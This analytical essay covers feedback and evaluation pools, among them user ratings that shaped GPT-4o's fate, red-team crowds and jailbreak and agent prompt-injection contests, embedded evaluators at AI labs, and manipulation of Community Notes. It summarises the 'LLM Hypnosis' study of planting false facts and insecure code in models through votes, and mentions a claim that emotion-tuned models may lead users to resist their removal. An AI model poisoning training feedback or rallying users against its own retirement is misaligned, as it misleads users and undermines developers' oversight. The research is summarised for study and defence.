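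All the available evidence is of public pressure. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) described a crisis of trust among customers two days before the end of Lai's sample. Cooper and Zafiroglu had found that ChatGPT's feedback buttons encourage individual ratings and discourage collective ones, so a group with a shared demand had good reason to make it elsewhere. Some campaigners may also have given GPT-5's answers a thumbs down to get GPT-4o back, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell. The company could check whether people who had rarely rated anything began to do so that August, and whether they marked down good answers as well as bad ones.

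OpenAI (2026) says it brought back GPT-4o because some paying users said they liked the model's warmth and wanted more time to adapt, and that this feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A self-selected group therefore influenced how newer models behave for everyone, apparently by persuading the company rather than by skewing its training data.

The second protest was larger, but it failed. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, pointing out that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That could still be many people, since 0.1% of 100 million users is 100,000. The figure may also understate the model's popularity, because many users would have had to pay to choose it. Some of its admirers began building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

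The campaigners were customers asking for a product they valued, so it would be unfair to call this capture just because they had a stake. A more troubling possibility, which *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) attributes to one researcher, is that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions may lead them to oppose its removal. If so, a developer's training choices can give users a stake in a model, and those users then give the developer feedback on whether to keep it.

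### Planting false claims with votes

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether a user could deliberately teach a model something false through ordinary feedback. They simulated an attacker who could write prompts and rate the answers, but could not write the answers or access the training system. They mixed the attacker's ratings with ordinary ones and used them to train small open models with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

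| What the attacker tried to plant | Hostile examples | Test | Bad answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 200 of 2,000 | Choose between two statements | 65% |
| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 | Choose between two statements | 81% |
| False financial news | 100 of 10,100 | Choose between two statements | 73% |
| Insecure computer code | 200 of 2,000 | Write code freely | 60% |
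| False facts | 5,000 of 10,000 | Answer freely | 16% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false statement about the animal 5% of the time and the false financial news 34% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so a rate of 65% shows a large change but not a firm belief. The model's score on a short test of academic knowledge stayed at around 60% after the attack about the animal and rose by about two points after the one about financial news, so a developer that checked only such scores would not notice either attack.

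False facts rarely appeared when the model answered in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, it reverted to what it had learned earlier, even when 40% of the examples were hostile. The attack on code worked much better, probably because the model could already write the insecure version and training only had to make that version more likely. Developers who let a coding assistant learn from users' votes therefore have more reason to worry than developers concerned about false facts, such as invented animals.

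In most of these tests, 10% of the training examples were hostile, far more than one person could supply to a popular chatbot. In the more relevant test, which had 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the hostile share was only about 1%, yet the success rate fell only from 81% to 73%. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of hostile examples matters more than their share. If that held at any scale, one determined user could do harm with a few hundred votes.

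But the researchers did not test shares of hostile ratings below about 1%. In a product that trains on a million ratings, 100 hostile ones would be 0.01%, and reaching 1% would take 10,000. One person would struggle to submit that many unnoticed, though coordinated accounts might manage it.

The training method matters too. The main experiments trained the model directly on users' votes, without the separate reward models that Meta combines. With a second direct method, the model picked the false statement about 11% of the time and produced it in 5% of free answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to the earlier ones, but they are clearly much weaker. The study shows that capture is possible in small models trained on unfiltered votes, but gives no evidence that anyone has done this to a commercial chatbot.

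### What providers say about filtering

Hillel and colleagues could not test the safeguards in commercial systems, because companies keep them private. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published filter is easier to evade. In its account of the April 2025 update, OpenAI describes how it used the ratings but does not mention any check for trolls, coordinated accounts or people who rate unusually often.

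Meta has disclosed more, but the details are not very reassuring. Han and colleagues noticed that users seldom gave hearts to refusals, even when the chatbot was right to refuse. They tried to remove such examples with a safety filter, but it helped only slightly. They ultimately applied no major filtering and kept hostile examples in the data, relying on the separate safety score to prevent dangerous answers. That score may stop a troll who wants the chatbot to be abusive, but it would probably do little to stop someone who wants it to recommend a particular brand, because such an answer can be safe.

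## Red-teamers: volunteers, prize competitors and contracted assessors

As developers came to rely on red-teamers' findings, they recruited different people. In 2022 Anthropic described hiring crowd workers to look for faults in its models. In 2023 several AI companies let thousands of conference visitors test their models, and by 2025 they were sponsoring contests with large cash prizes. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside specialists access to their internal systems. The rewards also changed, as did the kinds of fault people had reason to look for.

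### Crowd workers paid by the set

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic hired 324 people in the United States, nearly all through MTurk, to make an AI assistant behave badly. At each turn of the conversation, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

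About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, on average more than 600 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everyone else. The main results of the comparison between models hardly changed when the researchers allowed for the most prolific workers. But Anthropic also used many of the workers' choices to train a reward model that scored replies for harm, and it had let the workers decide for themselves what "harmful" meant. A few dozen people's sense of harm therefore probably had a large influence on that model.

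Nothing suggests that these people wanted a particular verdict. Workers on MTurk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so they gained by finishing quickly. Some kept reusing one sentence with a word or two changed, which Ganguli and colleagues attributed to how they paid the workers. The researchers also saw no attempts by the workers to obtain harmful computer code, and Anthropic's staff found a type of attack missing from the workers' data.

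The crowd workers and later reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had worked, which matters more when a prize depends on the answer. When three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 attacks, agreement among them and the original attacker was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### From a conference hall to cash prizes

In August 2023, about 2,200 visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, tried to find faults in eight companies' chatbots. They competed for points in 50-minute sessions and produced some 17,000 conversations, or about eight each. A time limit like this makes it hard for a few people to supply most of the findings, but it also prevents people from finding faults that take days to uncover.

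Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025 rewarded persistence. Participants had to get a guarded version of its Claude model to answer forbidden questions at eight successive levels. Four of the 339 participants passed all eight, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. Anthropic most wanted to learn of any single method that worked on every level, but only one of the four had found one.

The following month Gray Swan, an AI security company, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, opened a much larger contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules. Agents are models that can act through other software, for example by buying goods or opening files. Across 22 models, more than 62,000 attempts succeeded, an average of about 31 per person. If the successes were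 as concentrated as the attacks by Anthropic's crowd workers, about 300 people would have produced nearly 50,000 of them.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped to sponsor the contest and had models in it, which gave them a stake in the verdicts. The organisers kept the judging at some distance from the companies by having an AI judge check each entry first and letting competitors appeal to experts at the government institute. They also hid the models' names. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later Gray Swan contest in which 464 participants made 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models. Each participant saw the models under a different set of false names, so that people would not all start with the same one. Hidden names make it harder for someone to concentrate on a rival company's model, although a competitor who knows a model's usual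 wording might still recognise it, as attackers did in the Arena simulations.

These contests have become routine. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists rounds of one Gray Swan contest in late 2025, early 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. Reflection was also co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty with other developers, which it called the largest AI red-teaming challenge so far. People can now earn a regular income from breaking AI models, and those who do have different reasons for taking part than curious visitors at a convention.

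### What a prize encourages people to find

The 2025 agent contest had a prize pool of $171,800, or less than $3 for each successful attack. The organisers rewarded total successes, speed, and being the first to break a model, rather than paying a flat rate. But any prize for quantity favours a competitor who finds one weakness and repeats it with small changes. At a flat $3 per success, someone who found a pattern that produced 100 successes in an hour would earn $300, while someone who spent 20 hours on one rare and dangerous fault would earn $3.

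*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that many of the winning entries belonged to clusters of nearly identical attacks that worked on several models and tasks. When the researchers turned the entries into a permanent test, they kept at most five for each pairing of a task and a model, 4,700 in all. That cap would have removed good attacks as well as copies, so the 4,700 is not a count of distinct faults. The 62,000 isn't one either, because it includes the copies, and it partly reflects how hard people worked for the prizes as well as how unsafe the models were.

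Skill gained during a contest can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI's o3 entered late, after competitors had had time to practise, and the researchers warn that this may have made it look weaker than it was.

An all-or-nothing prize like Anthropic's avoids paying for trivial variations. But most participants earn nothing, even someone who clears seven of the eight levels, so people who need a reliable income may stay away.

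Regular contests also give competitors a reason to withhold a discovery. Suppose a competitor finds a method in July that would win $1,000 now or $5,000 in a bigger contest in the autumn. If there is a 40% chance that the method will still work and be unclaimed by then, waiting is worth $2,000 on average, but the fault stays unfixed in the meantime. Bonuses for the first break make waiting less attractive, because a rival may collect them. Organisers would struggle to tell whether competitors are withholding methods, since a method saved for later looks the same as one discovered later.

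Companies have paid people to find faults in ordinary software for much longer, through bug bounties. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with freelance security researchers. As a programme aged, the chance of finding another fault fell faster than rewards could reasonably rise, which gave researchers a strong incentive to move to new programmes where easy faults remained. If AI red-teamers behave the same way, a fall in successful attacks on an old model could mean either that the model has become safer or that the best attackers have left.

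### How curl's bounty filled with bad reports

The clearest case of a reward lowering the quality of a pool is curl, a free data-transfer program used by a vast amount of other software. For years, its few maintainers paid people who reported security faults. According to its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, the reward programme paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025.

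When 15% of reports describe real faults, the maintainers have to read about seven reports to find one, and at 5% they have to read 20. Many of the bad reports came from chatbots, which can produce a plausible description of a fault that does not exist.

The participation calculation explains why people sent chatbot-written reports. Suppose a bounty pays $1,000. A careful researcher who spends 20 hours on a report with a 50% chance of success expects $25 an hour. Someone who has a chatbot write a report in two minutes, with a 1% chance of success, expects $300 an hour. The chatbot user profits even though 99 reports in 100 are worthless, because the maintainers are the ones who spend time checking them.

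Stenberg tried milder remedies first, according to LWN, a news site about free software. He used a form to ask reporters to declare any use of AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. He banned offenders, but they could return the next day with new accounts. Public shaming helped, but not enough. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying bounties. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said the bounty gave people "too strong incentives" to make up problems in bad faith.

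The falling share of valid reports could reflect new people arriving, old contributors becoming careless, or both. These explanations are hard to tell apart because people can replace their accounts for free. AI use was not a reliable sign of bad faith. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections, so curl would have missed some real findings under an effective ban on AI.

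When the payments end, people who came only for the money have no reason to stay, while those who enjoy the work or rely on the software remain. Honest researchers who live on bounties may also leave.

AI red-teaming contests are better protected against invented faults. Gray Swan's judge can examine what the model did and reject a failed attack with little effort, whereas a curl maintainer had to investigate each claim by hand. Thousands of real but repetitive faults are therefore a bigger risk for contest organisers than invented ones.

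### Moving the assessors inside

Contests test a model from the outside, usually when it is finished or nearly finished. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model may do harm inside the company developing it long before release. Some risks also depend on that company's monitoring and procedures, which a contest cannot examine.

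Outside specialists had tested models before, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. METR asked people not to describe its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR had worked under confidentiality agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

By October 2026, the terms were much better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic cannot veto their findings. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors.

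A prize competitor earns more by finding more faults, whereas an embedded assessor needs the company to let them in again, which a harsh report could put at risk. Contests may therefore exaggerate a model's weaknesses, while embedded assessors may understate them. Even an honest assessor makes many small judgments about what to examine and how strongly to word a doubt, and the wish for a good working relationship could bias all of them slightly in the company's favor.

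Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has an unusually visible stake of this kind. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot and the intention to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027. The details of the broader assessment are not final, so OpenAI will have read the report on the pilot before it settles the terms.

### Money, access and the right to publish

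The assessors disagree about whether the companies they evaluate should pay them. METR is funded by donations, accepts no funding from AI companies and declines donations made or directed by employees of the leading developers. It considers independent funding crucial to its accuracy. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should earn a fair market rate from the organisations they assess, as in established industries. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the result and bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it.

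Donations leave an assessor free to offend a company, but may not pay for enough people to examine the whole industry. Fees can pay for more staff, but the assessor then risks losing a customer if it offends one. Either way, the assessor still depends on companies for access. METR also uses what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning that companies let it run their models without charge.

| Assessor and company | Team or length | Money from the company | Limits on publishing |
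|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | No funding, but free use of models | Anthropic can require redactions within set categories, and decides what falls within them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Apollo usually asks for a market rate | OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

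Several of the terms are meant to limit the companies' influence. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report and will disclose which requests for access OpenAI declined. It can take a dispute to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its working conditions and limitations in public an essential part of its agreement. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which normally restrict job moves between an assessor and the company it has assessed. They matter because an assessor who hopes for a job at OpenAI has a personal reason to be agreeable.

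OpenAI also controls other things that affect the verdict. It approves the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

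In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that the pilot falls well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

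Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is the least like an auditor because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. If a company might buy its assessor, the assessor has far more at stake than its fee, although the refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

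### A finding that outsiders cannot check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, shows how much these terms matter. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR used its right to disclose that Anthropic had made these redactions.

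Earlier in the year, METR had run a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. The later study dealt with more commercially valuable secrets, which probably explains much of the difference, since companies have more reason to keep evidence private as assessors get closer to what matters most.

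A British House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. On 4 December, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to supply the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. This worrying conclusion is some evidence that METR doesn't only publish what companies want to hear. A finding that Anthropic disputed would be a stronger test of METR's independence, because Anthropic broadly agreed with this one and its chief executive had already called for companies to slow down.

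Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges believes that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The last point is the strongest, because bank examiners, with whom Anthropic has compared its evaluators, can enter a bank even if its managers disliked their last report.

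The social ties are harder to weigh because a strict ban on them could exclude much of the expertise. Li found the same trade-off among grant reviewers. None of this shows that METR has softened a verdict.

### What happens when auditors work for the audited

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative in a two-year randomised trial with 473 factories. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Independent measurements showed that 59% did.

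The researchers chose a group of factories at random, assigned auditors to them at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements without warning, and in the second year the auditors earned more if they were accurate. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the pollution limit. The factories also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer expect a favourable report.

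The trial is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives can change verdicts, but it doesn't show which reform changed them, since the researchers introduced several together. It may also overstate the danger in other settings. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between the consulting fees American accountants earned from companies they audited and the accountants' willingness to warn that a struggling client might fail. They suggested that accountants feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations more than losing the fees.

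AI assessors also have reputations to protect, and METR and Transluce are more financially independent than Gujarat's auditors were. But concern for its reputation makes an assessor more careful only if somebody can discover its mistakes, which is difficult when the evidence is secret. The developers also still choose who assesses them.

The nearest equivalent to Gujarat's repeat measurements would be for a second team, chosen by someone other than the developer, to repeat a sample of the first team's work with the same access. Governments could arrange this without publishing secrets. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments might support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

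## Community Notes: raters who decide which corrections are shown

Community Notes is more open than any of the AI feedback pools. It lets users of X, formerly Twitter, write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and their ratings decide whether X shows it to everyone. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1.3 million people had given about 184 million ratings by December 2025. Outsiders cannot check much of METR's evidence about Anthropic, but anyone can download every Community Notes rating since the programme began in January 2021. X also publishes the code that turns ratings into decisions, so researchers can rerun it with some of the raters left out.

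The stakes rose in steps that researchers can date. During the pilot, a small group of users in the United States wrote notes that appeared only on a separate website. In late 2022 X began to show approved notes under posts in everyone's feed, then extended the programme to users worldwide. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared.

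In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its professional fact-checkers in the United States with a version of Community Notes, and TikTok and YouTube have built similar systems. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) reports that Meta now counts 1.4 million contributors and began testing notes in sixteen Latin American countries in September 2026. But Meta and TikTok do not publish their ratings, so nearly all the evidence comes from X.

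### How bridging works

In the pilot, X favoured the notes that received the most "helpful" ratings. Contributors tended to approve of notes by people on their own political side, so a larger side could outvote a smaller one. X therefore adopted bridging, which gives more weight to agreement between people who usually disagree than to a simple majority.

The algorithm treats "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It then models each rating as a sum of four parts:

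predicted rating = general level + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The general level is how favourable ratings are overall, and leniency is how far one rater departs from it. The algorithm also gives each rater and each note a viewpoint, a positive or negative number, based on which raters tend to agree, without any labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. When a rater and a note have viewpoints with the same sign, their product is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The main line of disagreement on X usually matches politics, according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

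The algorithm fits values to all the ratings, with a penalty for values far from zero. The penalty on helpfulness is five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoint, so when shared viewpoint could explain a note's support, the algorithm mostly attributes the support to viewpoint. X shows a note only if its helpfulness is above 0.40 and it passes further checks, including one that its viewpoint is not too extreme.

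Suppose blue raters have a viewpoint of 0.5 and red raters −0.5, and the general level and everyone's leniency are both 0.17, about average on X. With those values fixed, four notes with twenty ratings each would score as follows.

| Ratings | Share who said "helpful" | Helpfulness | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 blue raters and 9 of 10 red raters approve | 90% | 0.49 | Yes |
| All 18 blue raters approve, both red raters reject | 90% | 0.19 | No |
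| All 20 raters are blue and approve | 100% | 0.28 | No |
| All 10 blue raters approve, all 10 red raters reject | 50% | 0.14 | No |

The first two notes have the same approval rate, but only the first has support from both camps. Four more approvals from blue raters would raise the second note's score only from 0.19 to 0.20, while four approvals from red raters would raise it to 0.42, enough for X to show the note. Three more rejections from red raters would lower the first note's score from 0.49 to 0.39, and X would hide it.

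Bridging therefore makes it hard for one camp to win by numbers alone, a protection that Arena's voting system lacks, but it also gives each camp something close to a veto. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025), in *The trust-consensus paradox*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, examined the 25 proposed notes with the most votes. They judged 11 accurate and necessary, but X had shown only two of those 11.

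Renée DiResta, who has researched election rumours for years, describes a more recent example in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026). Influencers claimed that officials were rigging the ballot count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed the claim, and both people and AI programs wrote notes about it. None of the notes got enough agreement to appear.

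### Earning the right to write

To join, a person needs an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and a clean recent record on X. New contributors can only rate notes. Their rating score rises when a rating matches the note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't. Once the score reaches 5, they can also write notes (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*). Writers can lose that right if other contributors keep rejecting their notes, and must then earn it back by rating.

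These rules keep out people who will not make an effort. They also reward contributors for predicting the result, much as labelling firms do when they drop raters who disagree with their colleagues.

The rules are less effective against a patient partisan. Most people can agree that a note about a fake advertisement is helpful, and about half of the notes that X shows concern subjects other than politics and public affairs. Someone who cares about only one politician could earn a good score by rating other notes honestly, then rate dishonestly only on that politician's posts.

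### A busy minority

About 20% of raters give 80% of the ratings. This is normal for a pool that people join freely, and Anthropic's red-teaming crowd was at least as lopsided. Nudo and colleagues measured the concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone gives the same number of ratings and approaches 1 if one person gives them all. It rose from 0.69 in 2021 to 0.78 in 2022 and 0.81 in 2023, then was 0.79 in both 2024 and 2025. Concentration thus stopped rising after 2023, although the researchers conclude that a shrinking core of contributors increasingly dominates the ratings.

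Busy raters also keep returning to notes on the same people's posts. As someone rates more notes, the number of different authors whose posts those notes address levels off at around 430. It would level off at about 970 if raters picked posts at random from the same set.

Nudo and colleagues measured raters' political leaning using 18 million ratings of notes on posts by authors whom earlier researchers had classed as Republican or Democratic. They scored each rater from −1 (always sides against Republicans and with Democrats) to 1 (the opposite). The average was −0.08, close to balanced, but few raters were near the middle. Raters formed two clusters at every level of activity for which the paper gives figures, and the clusters were furthest apart among the most active tenth. That group also leaned more Republican than the rest.

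The score does not necessarily measure bias. A rater who saw only notes criticising Republican posts, and approved 40 of 50, would score −0.6 even if those 40 notes were accurate. Scores based on a few dozen ratings are also less precise than those based on thousands, which blurs the two clusters among less active raters and could explain part of the difference. Still, the pattern fits the theory that people with more at stake contribute more.

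Politically motivated contributors can be useful. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research in which people with strong political motives flagged twice as many posts as others did, with no notable drop in quality. Without such people, X would have fewer notes to choose from.

### Rerunning the algorithm without the busiest raters

Nudo and colleagues then removed the most active raters from the data and ran X's algorithm again. Without the top ten raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 notes that X should have shown (3%) no longer qualified. The algorithm also stopped classing 7,768 other notes as unhelpful. Removing the top 10,000 changed the results much more, especially for notes classed as unhelpful: of all the notes in that class before or after the removal, only 69% were in it both times. (The paper describes 10,000 raters as 0.007% of the total, but they are about 0.8% of 1.3 million.)

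The result shows that a few very active raters can affect which notes are shown, but not that their politics caused the effect. Removing any large block of ratings would change whether some borderline notes are shown. A fairer test would compare this result with the effect of removing the same number of ratings from ordinary contributors. The researchers also held everything else fixed, but other people might have rated the same notes if the busiest raters had been absent.

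To guard against this kind of dependence, X recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters and asks for more ratings if the new score is too low.

X had about 1.3 million registered contributors in November 2025, but de la Fuente and colleagues found that the number who rated anything each month had stayed roughly flat for two years, as had the number of ratings. Membership can still change while the total stays flat. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* that 63% of people who wrote their first note in early 2023 were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024. New writers are a little more likely to stay if X shows their note, so people who write about divisive subjects may be more likely to leave.

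### How few bad raters it takes

Truong and colleagues tested X's algorithm on simulated ratings so they could decide in advance which notes deserved to appear. Their main datasets had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings.

The algorithm made many mistakes even when every rater was honest. In the main datasets, it withheld more than 40% of the helpful notes. In a smaller test where every rater judged every note, it withheld only 1.3%. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from a shortage of ratings and would exist even without partisan raters.

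The researchers next added bad raters, who rated poor notes honestly but marked good ones as unhelpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the system published only unhelpful notes. The bad raters did not need to coordinate. In another version, they targeted only helpful notes with one political viewpoint, and between 5% and 20% of raters were enough to suppress those notes.

The breakdown was sudden because a filter drops raters who often disagree with the final verdicts. While bad raters made up less than about 10% of the pool, the filter removed most of them. Above 12%, they began to change the verdicts, so they no longer stood out as the raters who disagreed. A median would have remained reliable until they made up half the pool.

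On X, 12% of all raters would be more than 150,000 people, far more than in any known campaign. A campaign that targets only a few posts needs many fewer people, because three raters supply 15% of the ratings on a note that has 20.

Selvam and colleagues studied the opposite danger, that a group could get a bad note shown. Its members would first build up rating histories that made them look like they belonged to different camps, then all support the same note. Their ratings would have the same effect as the four red approvals in the example above, but the red raters would be impostors. Using real ratings up to January 2025, the researchers looked at notes with at least ten ratings and a below-median helpfulness score. Fewer than ten coordinated ratings could have pushed up to 10.7% of these notes over the threshold.

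They also found that marking a note as unhelpful can sometimes raise its score. In the example, all 18 blue raters approved the second note and both red raters rejected it. If someone with a viewpoint of 0.9, far bluer than the others, also rejected it, its score would rise from 0.19 to 0.22. The algorithm would have predicted that this person would like the note most, so the rejection suggests that the other blue raters had a better reason than partisanship for approving it.

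The researchers put the cost of ten accounts and ten votes at $30.50, nearly all of it for phone plans. That estimate covers only the core of the algorithm. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes for X, and the paper describes several further defences:

- X looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in the same way, and can ignore their ratings.
- A note needs at least four helpful ratings from each side.
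- X compares the score from all ratings with the score from people whom it asked to rate, and withholds the note if the two differ too much.

X added the last of these because of this research. If only 1% of contributors could count towards the second score, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, which would cost around $3,000. A political campaign could easily afford that, but it would have trouble making 1,000 accounts look unrelated.

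The second and third defences can only stop a note from appearing, so they don't help a good note that opponents have pushed below the threshold. In the best-documented cases, people have tried to suppress good notes this way.

### Organised downvoting

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found what may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes. During Britain's 2024 general election, five accounts worked together to protect 84 posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and others linked to his Conservative Party. They marked 97% of the corrective notes on these posts as unhelpful and wrote their own notes saying no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two of the five were active almost only during the election.

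Notes shown on these posts were later hidden more often than usual. The five accounts may have contributed, but ordinary Conservative supporters were presumably rating the same notes, and five votes alone would seldom decide the outcome. Some of the group's objections were correct, and some of its efforts failed. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts, so it is unknown whether anyone paid for the work.

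Other campaigns are public. In 2024 an influencer with more than 100,000 followers claimed that Hurricane Milton was a "manufactured weather event", then asked followers to vote down the note correcting the claim. De la Fuente and colleagues found a surge of "unhelpful" ratings within an hour, after which the note disappeared. Given the timing, the appeal probably worked. Another commentator, Jackson Hinkle, made 24 such appeals that year, and about half of the posts no longer have a visible note.

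Many notes disappear without any appeal, so the loss of half of Hinkle's notes is less striking than it sounds. At the usual rate of 30%, about seven of the 24 would have disappeared, compared with the roughly twelve that did. Notes on political posts and on popular accounts also disappear more often than others. The appeals may well have had an effect, but there are too few notes to estimate its size.

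The same report found no strong evidence that any foreign influence operation had worked. It did find dozens of citations of Kremlin-linked websites in notes that X had shown, which propagandists or careless volunteers could have added.

### Notes that disappear

X keeps updating a note's score after displaying the note. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between December 2022 and June 2024, and found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status and disappeared.

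Their study is also a good test of what happens when the stakes rise, because a note matters far more once everyone can see it. They compared the four hours before each note appeared with the four hours after. Ratings jumped by 39% the moment a note appeared. Raters who usually agreed with the note's author became more favourable, while those who usually disagreed became less favourable. Both changes were larger for notes that later disappeared.

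Each contributor has one rating per note, so most of the later ratings came from people who had not yet rated it. The group judging the note therefore changed just as its verdict began to matter. Some of the new raters probably wanted to save or remove the note, while others may have just noticed it for the first time. The ratings do not record why people rated.

The usual opponents supplied only 8% of the ratings in those eight hours. When the researchers reran the algorithm without the ratings these people gave after display, scores rose more for notes that had disappeared than for notes that stayed up. Chuai and colleagues conclude that notes disappear more because of polarised rating than because of poor quality.

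That conclusion is plausible, but the test is biased towards it. Removing a note's critics will nearly always improve its score, especially if it has many critics. Some notes also cross the threshold by luck, because the first few people to see them happen to like them, and further ratings then correct the mistake. The researchers point out that most ratings after display were positive, but a majority is not enough under a bridging rule.

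It is also unclear whether the busy Republican-leaning raters are responsible. If they were, notes on right-wing authors' posts should disappear more often than notes on left-wing authors' posts, but Chuai and colleagues found the opposite. The two studies cover different years and measure political leaning differently, which may explain the mismatch.

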